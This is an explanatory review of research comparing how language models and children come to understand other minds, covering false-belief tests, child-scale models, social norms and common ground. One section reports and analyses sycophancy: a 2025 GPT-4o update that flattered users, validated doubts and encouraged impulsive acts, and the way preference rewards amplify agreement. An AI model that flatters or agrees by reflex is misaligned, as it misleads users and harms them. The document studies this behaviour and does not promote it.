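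Training can transfer better than this in children. The preschoolers who practised sentences about what somebody said then improved on theory of mind tests, but they had already spent years dealing with people. Sarangi and Salam tested one fairly small model, and a larger one might have more to build on.

### Learning to please

When people supply the reward, a model can learn to win their approval in ways that don't help them. The best-known example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

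OpenAI trains its models by rewarding answers for several qualities, such as being correct, safe or popular with users. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked useful individually, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish separate tests of each change, so the exact contribution of the buttons is unknown.

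The same preference for agreeable answers also affected the decision to release the update. In a trial, the small share of users who were given the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response.

A slight preference for agreement among raters can make a model agree much more often. Suppose that, between two equally good answers, raters choose the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. By the first formula above, the reward model learns to score the agreeing answer 0.2 points higher. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the second formula multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. A model that used to agree half the time would now agree 88% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how comparisons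 lead to a biased reward, which then makes the model more agreeable (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). It also proposes a training method that prevents the increase in agreement while otherwise staying as close as possible to the usual result.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of people's choices between answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs showed no difference, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. So raters often reward agreement with people who are right, not only flattery, and a model has to learn to tell the two apart. If it learns only that agreement tends to score well, even a small average difference could have a large effect on its behavior, as the calculation above shows.

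### Learning from real conversations

Unlike raters, who compare answers to questions they didn't ask, users have a purpose of their own and often explain what is wrong with an answer. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, studied WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In conversations of more than one turn, users asked again with a correction, clarification or other feedback in about 27% of their messages, and expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25%. After the fifth turn, they asked again with feedback in 83% of messages, presumably because satisfied users had left.

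The researchers had a small version of Llama rewrite its answers using what users said next, then trained it to prefer the rewritten answers to the originals. They also gave it a summary of each user's apparent tastes. Another model judged the results against ChatGPT's original answers. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% afterwards. A version that rewrote its answers without the users' feedback won 46.3%. Most of the gain came from giving the model a second attempt, and the feedback added about six percentage points.

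Even this was only partly an exchange, because the users had been responding to ChatGPT rather than Llama. To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, the researchers kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new answers to go between them. If a user had complained that ChatGPT's answer was too short, Llama learned from the complaint as though it were about its own answer.

The feedback also needed heavy filtering. Some users gave harmful advice or contradicted their own earlier requests. *WildReward* (2026), which trained a reward model on the same collection, found that some users objected when a model correctly refused a request. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewritten answer that an existing reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. A user's feedback therefore counted mainly when the resulting answer scored well on a model of earlier preferences.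 Without filtering, the gain on their user-based tests shrank to 2.5 points.

Training on feedback from conversations with 1,268 people gave better results than training on a similar number of examples from 10 people. This makes sense because a chatbot has to suit strangers. A child, by contrast, first needs to get along with the same handful of people every day.

### What a child's partners reward

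Families reward the wrong things too, as when parents praise bad drawings or give in to tantrums. But when a child talks, parents mostly respond to what the child means. In a 1970 study, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found that parents' approval depended much more on whether a child's statement was true than on whether it was grammatical.

Adults tend to correct children's grammar within ordinary replies. Salhan and colleagues review research showing that adults often rephrase what a child got wrong, and that they respond more to some errors, such as a missing subject, than to others. If a girl says "want ball", her father may ask, "Do you want the ball?" She learns how he understood her and how an adult would put it, and if he has misunderstood, she can say no. Even a puzzled "hm?" can prompt a child to repair her own sentence. From a thumbs-down, a model can learn that something went wrong,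 but not what. Users' written complaints are closer to the father's question, which is a good reason to learn from them even though they are noisy.

The people around a child also have wishes of their own. A brother who wants the same toy has no reason to agree with her, and she has to work out what he wants to get it. A chatbot's user may want the model to agree, and the model loses nothing by doing so.

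A family also lives with the results of what it rewards. A father who ends every quarrel by agreeing with his daughter will have more quarrels next week. In its first statement about GPT-4o, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A model that remembered its users would be more like a lasting partner, but memory alone would not change what those users reward. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

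## When does a finding about models tell us something about people?

The base version of OLMo 2 13B, trained only on text, got about three-quarters of the false belief passages right. Researchers who try to learn about people from results like this generally use one of four forms of argument. Each depends on an assumption about the data gap, and the gap weakens some of the conclusions and strengthens others.

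### A model with far more text succeeds

The simplest argument goes like this:

1. A model that learned only from text takes account of what a character knows.
2. Nobody built an idea of belief into the model.
3. Therefore, people could learn to do this from language alone.

The premises support the weaker conclusion that the text contains the necessary information and a general learning method can extract it. That conclusion refutes the claim that no learner could pick up this sensitivity from text without an inborn idea of belief, because one counterexample is enough. But for a child to learn the same thing from language, the information also has to be in what the child hears.

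Suppose a particularly revealing kind of passage appears once in every 100 million words. OLMo 2 7B would have been trained on about 20,000 of them in the main stage of pretraining, while most five-year-olds would never have heard one. If such passages appeared once in every 10,000 words, a five-year-old would have heard about 3,400, and the data gap would matter much less. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for beliefs.

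Linguists have had a similar debate about grammar since the 1960s. Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus is that children must be born with constraints on the grammars they consider, because the sentences they hear are compatible with many grammars, yet they reliably arrive at the right one. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, accept that a neural network could be evidence against this argument, but only if the network has no crucial advantage over children. At a minimum, they say, it should train on no more examples of a construction than a child typically hears. Applying this standard to beliefs would mean counting the episodes in which someone misses a change and then acts on outdated information, which is much harder than counting examples of a grammatical construction.

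The text that models train on also comes from people who already understood minds. In *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026) point out that language statistics are partly a product of human thought, as well as a possible source of it. Someone could learn to predict high tide from old tide tables, but that wouldn't show that the people who made the tables had learned the same way.

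Trott and colleagues agree that large models train on unrealistic amounts of text, but they think a model's success can still be informative. Once researchers know that the information is in the text, they can ask narrower questions, such as whether any model can learn it from fewer than a certain number of words.

### A model fails despite having far more text

The opposite result leads to a different argument:

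1. A model has trained on far more text than anyone encounters in a lifetime.
2. It is still less sensitive than people to what a character knows.
3. Therefore, people use something besides language statistics.

The data gap makes a model's failures more informative about people. If trillions of words don't teach a model to do something, a few tens of millions probably wouldn't either. Trott and colleagues treat a large model as an estimate of the most that anyone could learn from language statistics, so when the model does worse than people, they become more confident that people need something besides those statistics.

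The argument assumes, however, that the model learns whatever its text can teach. The Pythia models stayed at chance on the false belief passages, but OLMo 2 13B learned to some extent to take account of what others know, so Pythia's failure reflected the limits of Pythia and its training. A researcher who had tested only Pythia might have concluded that text can't teach a learner to do this.

One model is therefore enough to show that something can be learned from text, but to show that it can't be, researchers need failures from many models that differ in size, design and training. The study of 41 models supports such a claim much better than a study of one would. But the larger models in it did better, so a model outside the sample might do better still.

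A second assumption is that the model's training text includes everything useful in the language a child hears. The training text is vastly larger, but it leaves out tone of voice and nearly all speech to toddlers. If children learn about beliefs partly from how their mother sounds when she says "Oh, you *thought* it was in there", they are learning from language that the model never received.

Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, argues that a failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because the test may be a poor way to bring it out. People make logical errors every day, and we don't conclude that they can't reason. Tests also have to describe the problem to a model in words, which makes it hard to tell a failure of reasoning from an odd response to the wording, as with GPT-4's overcautious answers about faux pas. Van Dijk recommends rewording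 each question, running it several times and checking how confident the model was, since a model that gives a wrong answer a probability of 51% is much closer to being right than one that gives it 99%.

### A child-scale model succeeds

The third argument removes the data gap:

1. A model trains on about as many words as a child hears, with no more examples of the relevant kind.
2. It has no body or companions, and nobody built an idea of belief into it.
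3. It takes account of what characters know.
4. Therefore, the language a child hears contains enough information to learn this.

This would be the most informative of the four, because it concerns the language a child actually gets. None of the child-scale models described earlier has been given a balanced false belief test. But researchers have tested such models on grammar for years, and they disagree about what the results mean.

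Wilcox and colleagues, who include organisers of the BabyLM competition, are fairly optimistic. The best models in the 2023 contest, trained on up to 100 million words, got 85–86% of the BLiMP grammar pairs right, a few points below people and slightly above Llama 2, which trained on about two trillion words. The researchers also looked separately at the constructions that linguists have cited in arguments for innate grammar, and the models did about as well on these as on the rest. The researchers conclude that a neural network can learn a good deal of grammar from a human amount of language, though not yet in a way that resembles how people learn.

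Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, are more sceptical. They argue that BLiMP mostly tests grammar that is common in any large text, whereas Chomsky's argument is about constructions that children rarely hear. PoSH-Bench, a newer test, targets those constructions. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on it, where guessing would give 50%. The model was barely above chance at recognising correctly formed questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. Bazin and colleagues conclude that small models have neither refuted nor proved the case for innate grammar.

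The PoSH-Bench results are a good reason not to treat the question as settled. But they come from GPT-2, which isn't the best design for learning from little text. After training on 100 million words, GPT-2 scored 75% on BLiMP, compared with 86% for the best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed. Testing the stronger designs on PoSH-Bench would show how much of the failure is due to GPT-2.

Other differences also remain when the number of words is matched. The winner of the 2023 contest went over its 100 million words more than 450 times. The organisers have defended such repetition because people can go back over what they remember, but Bazin and colleagues object that this assumes a lot about how children learn grammar. Wilcox and colleagues retrained the winning design with only 20 passes. Its BLiMP score fell from 85% to 83%, but its score on a supplementary test, which covers skills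 such as judging whether an answer fits a question, fell from 77% to 67%. The comparison is rough because they couldn't reproduce the original training exactly. Still, it suggests that repetition may matter more for following a conversation than for judging a single sentence, and a false belief story has to be followed over several sentences.

Researchers also disagree about what a child-like collection of text should contain. According to Bazin and colleagues, only about 10% of the text used by the 2024 BabyLM winner was speech to children, and one of the 2025 winners used none. The standard BabyLM collection includes Wikipedia articles. If a model trained on Wikipedia passed a false belief test, researchers would have to check that its training text didn't describe the Sally-Anne test, a standard version of the task.

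Bazin and colleagues also found that the share of speech to children in the training data had no consistent effect on grammar scores. They take this as a sign that models and infants learn in different ways. That conclusion may be premature, because these tests only measure whether a model recognises the better sentence. When Bunzeck and Zarrieß had models finish sentences as well, training on speech to children made a large difference.

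### Subtracting what language statistics predict

The fourth argument uses a model as a distributional baseline. Psychologists who time how fast people read have long had to allow for the fact that common words are quicker to read than rare ones. Trott and colleagues think they should allow for predictability in the same way. If an experimenter changes a story so that David sees the wine move, the change also affects which word is likely to come at the end, and people might be responding to that. The argument is as follows:

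1. A model's word probabilities estimate how much of people's answers language statistics could account for.
2. After allowing for these probabilities, people's answers still depend on what the character knows.
3. Therefore, something besides language statistics affects people's answers.

To check the second premise, researchers fit two equations to the human answers and compare them:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a + bL \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{P}{1-P} = a + bL + cK$$

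Here $P$ is the probability that a person names the object's original location, $L$ is the model's log-odds for the same passage, and $K$ is 1 if the character missed the move and 0 otherwise. The researchers also control for factors such as which location the story mentions first. If the equation with $K$ fits reliably better than the one without it, the character's knowledge affects people's answers in a way that the model's probabilities don't capture.

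A language model's predictions can sometimes account for the whole of an effect seen in people. About 400 milliseconds after a person reads a word, the brain produces an electrical response called the N400, which is stronger when the word is unexpected. In two studies, James Michaelov and colleagues found that GPT-3's probabilities accounted for everything in the N400 that people's own guesses about the next word could explain, and also for the effect of how plausible the sentence was. Trott and colleagues cite this in reply to the objection that no model could ever fully account for a human effect.

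For beliefs, a language model leaves much of the variation in people's answers unexplained. Trott and colleagues reanalyzed the 2022 data on the wine story and the other passages, using GPT-3 as the model, and calculated how much of the variation in people's answers across passages each set of predictors explained.

| Predictors | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Controls only | about 3% |
| Controls and GPT-3's log-odds | about 33% |
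| Controls and the character's knowledge | 65.5% |
| All of these | about 66% |

Adding the character's knowledge to GPT-3's log-odds raises the figure by about 33 points, but adding the log-odds to the character's knowledge raises it by only half a point. So the two predictors overlap by about 30 points, which either one can account for alone.

The overlap shows that language statistics could produce part of the human pattern, given as much text as GPT-3 had. People might produce that part in another way, so it would be a mistake to credit the 30 points to language and the 33 to something else.

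The remainder has the same weakness as the argument from failure, because it depends on how good the model is. If a model strongly favoured the right location in every passage, its log-odds would follow the character's knowledge so closely that adding $K$ would improve the fit very little. The remainder would nearly disappear, even though nothing about people had changed.

GPT-3 was also not an ideal baseline, because this version had some instruction training, and Trott and colleagues now advise against using such models for this purpose. But the later study found a remainder for all 41 models it tested, many of them base models, so the result doesn't depend on using GPT-3.

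### What the word "thinks" adds

In the same study, people's response to the word "thinks" was near the middle of the models' range, so language statistics could in principle explain it, though not people's response to what a character knew. The data gap matters less for the claim about wording, because "think" is a very common word and the people in this study were adults. They have had plenty of chances to learn how speakers use it, though they may not have learned it from language statistics.

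People's position in the middle of the range depends on which models were sampled. Trott and colleagues found that larger models tended to respond more strongly to "thinks". If the sample had included more large models and fewer small ones, people would have been nearer the weak end. They would still have been within the range, which is enough for the argument, but it would be wrong to say that people respond to the word about as much as a typical model does.

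The researchers first noticed the effect of "thinks" in GPT-3's probabilities, then looked for it in the human answers they already had and found it there too. Using a model as a source of hypotheses largely avoids the data gap, because the evidence that people respond to the word comes from people. The amount of text GPT-3 was trained on doesn't affect that evidence.

### Large baselines or small ones?

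Trott and colleagues recommend starting with the largest open model available, because if it can't fully account for the human behavior being studied, a smaller one probably can't either. If it can, researchers should repeat the analysis with models trained on amounts of text closer to what a person encounters.

Wilcox and colleagues report that, up to a point, models that are better at predicting text are also better at predicting how long people take to read each word. Beyond that point, their predictions of reading times get worse, probably because the models are better than people at predicting rare words. A very large model can therefore fail to account for variation in reading times that a smaller one would have explained. Trott and colleagues acknowledge this, and their advice depends on what the experiment measures. Larger models predicted people's answers better on the false belief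 passages, so it makes sense to start with a large one there. For reading times, researchers would do better to test several sizes.

### What matching the word counts leaves open

If people do use something besides language statistics to answer these questions, it could be an inborn ability to think about minds, years of watching people look for things in the wrong place, or the experience of being misunderstood and having to explain. Neither the baseline nor a child-scale model can show which. Even if a child-scale model succeeded, children might still rely on any of these.

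Studies of people are better suited to finding out what people need. The adult homesigners in Nicaragua had their inborn abilities and decades of company, but without a shared language they did badly on false belief tasks. Van Dijk mentions people with aphasia, who have lost some of their language through brain damage. Some of them can still reason about what other people think. Together, these cases suggest that people may need language to develop this reasoning but can still do it with much less language afterwards. If so, adults must do more than predict words when they work out what someone believes.

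A model also has a kind of innate structure. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that keeps every word of a passage available while the model processes it. As Wilcox and colleagues note, human working memory is far more limited. If a transformer tracked beliefs after training on only as many words as a child hears, it would show that a learner with this memory advantage can learn to track beliefs from that many words.

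Researchers can run experiments on models that they could not run on children. van Dijk describes studies that remove a certain kind of sentence from a model's training text and test whether the model still learns the related grammar. Researchers could do the same with sentences like "she thinks it's raining". If a model trained without them learned to track what characters know just as well, that would weaken the idea that this grammar is essential for that skill, although children might still depend on it.

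Researchers can also train one model on text and another on the same text with images. Only the first tests what can be learned from language alone, but comparing the two shows what the images add. According to Trott and colleagues, adding images has not always made models better at predicting people's responses.

### Models as stand-ins for people

Some researchers use models in place of human participants. They describe a person to the model, give it a survey or an experiment, and treat its answers as an estimate of what such a person would say. For this purpose, the model can train on any amount of text and learn differently from people, as long as its answers match theirs.

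Human studies have problems too. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) points out that journals have tended to publish striking results and many well-known findings did not hold up when others repeated the experiments. Simulated participants could at least help researchers try out a study before paying human participants.

Models reproduce simple findings more often than complicated ones. Psychologists distinguish a main effect, which is the overall difference that one factor makes, from an interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. In the wine story, whether David saw the move makes a difference, which is a main effect. The word "thinks" helps models when a belief is false and hurts them when it is true, which is an interaction. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4 reproduced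 73–81% of published main effects in psychology but only 46–63% of interactions. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) describes a project that used Claude 3.5 to play more than 19,000 people in experiments on media and communication. The simulations reproduced 76% of main effects and 27% of interactions.

Models' success at reproducing the main effects may be overstated, because they could have read about the original studies. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of classic psychology experiments, found that some effects appeared only when the researchers named the experiment. A model that shows an effect only when given the name is probably recalling the result, so unpublished experiments are a fairer test.

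Effects also tend to come out larger in models than in people. Psychologists often measure an effect by dividing the difference between two groups by how widely answers vary. If the groups differ by 1 point and answers typically vary by 2, the effect is 0.5. If a model reproduces the 1-point difference but its answers vary by only half a point, the effect is 2. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) found this kind of overestimate when models ran at a low temperature, a setting that makes them choose their most probable answers. Higher temperatures produced more varied answers but also more unusable ones.

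Models' answers can also stop matching people's when a small edit to a question greatly changes its meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports this result even for Centaur, a model trained specifically on data from psychology experiments.

Which groups' answers a model can reproduce depends partly on which groups its training text is about. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) described a group to models by traits such as country, age, sex and education, and gave them questions from the World Values Survey. They then compared the models' answers with those of the real group. They used base models because post-training tends to narrow the range of opinions a model gives.

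Across 35 models, general ability accounted for 60% of the differences in how well their answers matched Canadians', but only 8% for people in Myanmar and 6% for Pakistanis. A more capable model was usually better at answering like a Canadian but not reliably better at answering like a Pakistani. The researchers also counted how often the largest cities of each country or region appeared in a sample of web text. General ability was more closely tied to how well models matched people in places whose cities appeared more often, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two measures. City mentions are a rough measure, because foreigners write about Karachi too, but the result fits with the fact that a model can only learn people's opinions if somebody has written them down.

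More training did help in many cases. In a separate set of 85 smaller models, all trained on the same kind of web text, those trained with more computing power did better at all three kinds of task the researchers tried, including the survey. But larger models were no better at reproducing how people avoid risk, even after the researchers trained them on data from experiments on risk avoidance.

Schröder and colleagues recommend checking a model against real people for every new use. This is easiest in places like Canada, where surveys are plentiful and models already do fairly well. Researchers studying rural Myanmar, where surveys are scarcer, have more reason to want a substitute for human respondents, but they will probably still have to survey people there to check the model.

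## When does a finding about people tell us something about models?

Developmental psychologists have studied for more than forty years what children understand about other minds, what helps them learn it, and the order in which they learn it. Researchers who study language models borrow from this work when they give models tests made for children, argue that models need the conversation children need, or expect models to master simple things before hard ones. Any of these inferences can fail if the original finding depends on something that children have and models don't.

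### What a test measures in a child and in a model

Psychologists usually expect a four-year-old who passes a false belief test to have other social abilities. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite research linking success on the test to detecting lies, understanding non-literal language and avoiding faux pas. Even in people, the link may be weaker than this research suggests. Rivière and colleagues cite studies in which the test agreed poorly with other measures of the same ability.

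Construct validity is how well a test measures what its designers want it to measure. It depends on who takes the test as well as on the questions. A page of multiplication problems measures how well a child multiplies, unless the child has a calculator.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) uses the mirror test as an example. Researchers put a red dot on a child's forehead and see whether the child touches the dot when looking in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects something red. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be a good one for children.

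They think people disagree about whether models have a theory of mind partly because they mean different things by it. Suppose a person sees an action $A$ and infers a mental state $M$, while a model given the same action produces $M'$:

$$M = f(A) \qquad\qquad M' = f'(A)$$

Some researchers ask whether a model's answers match people's ($M' = M$), and others ask whether the model reaches them as a person does ($f' = f$). Most reports of success concern the answers. Reports of failure often come from tests with altered stories, which researchers use to find out how a model gets its answers. Both kinds of report can be correct, because a model can match people's answers in some cases without reaching them as a person does. Similarly, a table of products gives the same answers as multiplication, but only for the numbers it contains.

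Hu and colleagues recommend tests that change the situation but keep the principle. In one test they describe, a model learns from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. It then has to predict what a character will do at a barrier with a hole in it.

A model can also give a right answer for the wrong reason. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model might say that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually there. Developers of commercial models may train them on published examples of the models' failures, which corrects their answers to those examples without necessarily improving anything else. For this reason, Hu and colleagues prefer open models that stay the same after release.

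Wrong answers can also mislead, because a story about a transparent bag tests knowledge of materials as well as of minds, and people make mistakes on such stories too. Turning a scene into text can add hints that a child watching dolls would not get. In one test story, a label "confusingly" gives the wrong contents, and that word could lead the reader to expect someone to be confused.

### Losing track of who did what

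OLMo 2 13B is one of the best open models on the 192 passages, but it still makes the mistakes about Marta described earlier, so a good score isn't enough. It often predicts that she will look for the wine in the garage, and it tends to identify her as the person who put it there.

Of the seven models that Rivière and colleagues tested, only one other favoured the old location when a passage said what Marta "thinks", and it was the smallest, with about a thousandth as many parameters. The rest may have avoided the mistake simply by favouring the wine's real location, which is always the right answer for Marta.

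The 13B model could usually name the character who had moved the object, which makes it odder that it wrongly predicted where that character would look. Rivière and colleagues suggest the model may have several overlapping sensitivities instead of one general ability to reason about beliefs.

The usual memory checks would not have revealed this, because the model answers fairly well when asked where the object was and where it is now. Researchers who borrow a test from child psychology therefore need to add checks for the mistakes models make.

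Researchers can also test directly whether a model's score indicates wider ability, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did by comparing theory of mind with pragmatics. Even if general capability explains some of the link they found, that link is better evidence about models than a similar link in children would be.

### Did models need more than text?

In 2022, Sap and colleagues argued that training larger models on more text was probably not the best way to give them social intelligence. They tested GPT-3 on two sets of questions and gave it worked examples.

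Each SocialIQA question describes an everyday situation and has three possible answers. In one question, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children all summer, and the model must choose what Tracy will want to do next. The right answer is to let Aubrey know that she is appreciated, but GPT-3 chose "save up for a vacation", which is what Aubrey might do. GPT-3 scored 55% on SocialIQA overall, more than 30 points below people. ToMi questions are about computer-generated stories like the one about Sally and Anne, and each has two possible answers. GPT-3 got 90–100% of the factual questions right but at most 60% of those about what characters thought.

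Besides reporting bias, Sap and colleagues pointed out that text doesn't show what a writer decided not to say. If someone asks where Taylor lives and hears "somewhere in the U.S.", they consider what the speaker could have said instead and infer that the speaker probably doesn't know or doesn't want to tell. Because people learn language by using it with others, Sap and colleagues suggested that models might need interaction too.

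Later results vary widely by task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in tests that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025, as reproduced by de Haan and colleagues.

| Test | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | o1 (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories about beliefs and actions (BigToM) | 98.0 | 96.8 | 98.8 |
| Reworded ToMi stories | 59.5 | 68.3 | 73.0 |
| What a person at home believes (MMToM-QA) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 95.1 |
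| What that person is trying to get (MMToM-QA) | 39.8 | 24.5 | 59.2 |
| Every question about a conversation answered correctly (FANToM) | 11.1 | 37.9 | 37.9 |

On ToMi, GPT-4o seems to have made no progress since GPT-3, but the comparison is rough because the rewording made the stories harder. OpenAI's o1 did better overall but had the same weakness on true beliefs as o1-preview, described earlier. FANToM uses conversations that people join and leave, and one wrong answer fails the whole set of questions. Even so, a person who kept track of who was in the room should be able to answer most of them.

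SocialIQA scores were already rising in 2022. Sap and colleagues noted that PaLM, a larger model than GPT-3 trained only to predict text, without any interaction, had scored 73%. That was 18 points above GPT-3 but still below people. Another large model scored only 45%, so size alone doesn't explain PaLM's result.

It is hard to say whether the forecast was right, because developers did not rely on text alone. They added training on human feedback, one of the remedies Sap and colleagues proposed. But a version of GPT-3 with such training had done about as well as the original on SocialIQA, so feedback brought little immediate improvement. Later gains on false belief stories often came with reasoning training, which involves no conversation partner.

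The evidence has supported the claim least for ordinary false belief stories, since the base version of OLMo 2 13B did fairly well on them after training on text alone. The claim has had better support for keeping track of what several people know during a conversation.

### The order in which abilities appear

OLMo 2 learned some things in the same order as children. It was good at grammar long before it did well on false belief stories, and it could report where an object was before it could predict where a character would look.

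The models' order of success on true and false belief stories differed from children's. In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' OLMo 2 results, described earlier, the two smaller base models did far better on true belief stories than on false belief stories, as three-year-olds do, but the two larger ones did better on false belief stories. The researchers found the same trend across the 17 models they tested.

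Adults also did slightly worse on the true belief passages, but the gap is far larger in models. The children described earlier who begin to fail the easy version of the task may be expecting a trick, and something similar may happen in large models.

Children also usually understand that people can like different things before they understand that people can believe different things. *CogToM* (2026) ordered tests by the age at which children pass them, and found that many models were nearly as good as people at questions about complex emotions, which children master late, but failed simple questions about preferences. Qwen-7B-Chat, a small and fairly old model, scored only 5% on a task about which foods people find yummy or yucky. A score that low suggests that the model consistently misread the question, so it may not show how well the model can answer questions about preferences.

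The MMToM-QA results in the previous table support the same conclusion, since all three models were better at working out what a person believed than what they were trying to get. Kim and colleagues used a version that replaced the names of objects and places with letters, so a model couldn't rely on knowing what people usually want from a fridge. The low scores may be partly due to this unusual format.

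One possible reason for the difference is that toddlers see people enjoy or refuse food at every meal, while writers seldom explain that one person likes broccoli and another doesn't. Many novels do describe hidden feelings and mixed emotions. Children's memory and attention also improve as they grow, which affects what they can learn at each age, and models don't mature in this way.

We might still expect a model to learn one task before another if the second requires the first, though even this is uncertain, given OLMo 2 13B's mistakes about who put the wine in the garage.

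### Knowing what people find appropriate

People learn social norms partly by taking part in social life and noticing the looks they get when they break one. This might suggest that a model without such experience would know little about those norms.

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 37 kinds of behaviour in 15 situations, making 555 combinations such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. There were also 555 participants, all from the United States, who each rated 50 combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each combination.

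Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages. They were off by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than that of any participant's own ratings. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each came closer than at least 98% of participants.

The comparison with individuals favours the models, because they predicted an average while people gave their own views. Someone who knows that most Americans would disapprove of a dog in church, but wouldn't mind it herself, would be scored as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness are mostly reporting what they think the shared norm is. It would be fairer to ask people to predict the average too. The 89% figure doesn't have this problem, since it comes from comparing the model's estimates with the averages.

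The researchers go too far in attributing the result to learning from language alone, because all four models also had post-training. But none of the models had direct experience of situations such as bus rides or job interviews. People have evidently written enough about these situations for a model to learn what people generally find acceptable.

The models also shared some mistakes. All four underestimated how appropriate it is to mumble at the movies by about two points or more, perhaps because "mumbling" sounds rude even though it disturbs others less than talking. Three greatly underestimated how appropriate it is to read in church, where people often read hymns and prayers. Strimling and colleagues suggest that judging such cases may require experience. But GPT-5 rated reading in church too high, and GPT-4.5's largest error, about waving to a friend in one's own room, nearly disappeared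 in Claude Sonnet 4. These mistakes therefore don't show a fixed limit on what models can learn without experience.

### Building common ground

Knowing what most people think is different from keeping track of what one partner knows. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines common ground as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation share and know they share. If two friends have agreed to call an odd-looking chair "the spider", they can use that name without describing the chair again.

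*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models build common ground in a live text chat. A "director" saw 12 pictures of baskets with no obvious names, arranged in a set order, and described them. A "matcher" had the same pictures plus four others, and had to pick out the director's 12 and put them in the same order. Each pair was two people, two copies of GPT-5.2, or one of each, and did the task four times with the same baskets in a new order each time.

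Human pairs' accuracy rose from about 80% to over 90% while they used fewer words. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket after trying several descriptions. Pairs of models started higher, at 92%, but fell to 77%. They used about three times as many words as people in the first round and didn't use fewer later. When a model directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round. The model sometimes described baskets in the wrong order or added new details to a description that had already worked. Some people tried asking questions and then seemed to give up.

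Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed no sign of being able to build common ground. The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence for this than the long descriptions, because the researchers had turned off the model's reasoning to get quick answers. When they turned it on, pairs of models scored 92–100% in the last round, but their descriptions stayed long. This suggests that a lack of reasoning caused some of the errors, although the researchers ran each of these conditions only once or twice. Developers have since released stronger models.

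Models may adapt better when they get feedback on whether they succeeded. In another 2026 experiment, by Jones and others and described by Zeng and colleagues, partners learned after each of 50 rounds whether the matcher had chosen correctly. Pairs of models became more accurate and more consistent in their wording, as human pairs did. Pairs of one person and one model still did badly, even when the researchers told the model to write more like a person.

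Models show similar weaknesses in other kinds of conversation. In *Communicating about Space* (2026), partners who each saw only part of a scene had to combine what they knew to answer questions about it. Human pairs answered 95% of the questions correctly, while models averaged 50%, though the models varied widely in quality. The models also used more words and did much less than people to clear up misunderstandings.

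*DigitalCoach* (2026) compared models and people as coaches for someone learning to use software. The models asked the learner for information in only 2% of what they said, compared with 7% for human coaches. They also gave more instructions, explained less, and did not point out mistakes unless the learner asked. Even a coach who knows the software well can't adjust to what the learner has understood without checking it.

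These weaknesses fit with a 1989 study by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark, in which people who took part in a matching task like the one with baskets did better than people who only overheard it. The participants could ask questions until they understood. A model in pretraining is always in the overhearer's position, so it gets no practice at this kind of exchange. Post-training may also contribute, since it often rewards a complete answer to a single request, which could teach a model to explain everything at once.

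Like people, models can learn to communicate better from the results of their own attempts. According to Zeng and colleagues, one group trained an open model on whether its descriptions had been understood, and the model got better at the task but still did worse than people. Another group's training shortened models' messages by up to 26%.

### Which findings have carried over?

Findings about people have applied best to models when they concern language and the structure of the task. Models, like children, learn grammar and the locations of objects before they do well on false belief stories, and the word "thinks" affects their answers as it affects adults'. Findings that depend on how children grow up have applied less well. Unlike children, models don't reliably understand preferences before beliefs, and passing a false belief test tells us less about a model's other abilities than about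 a child's.

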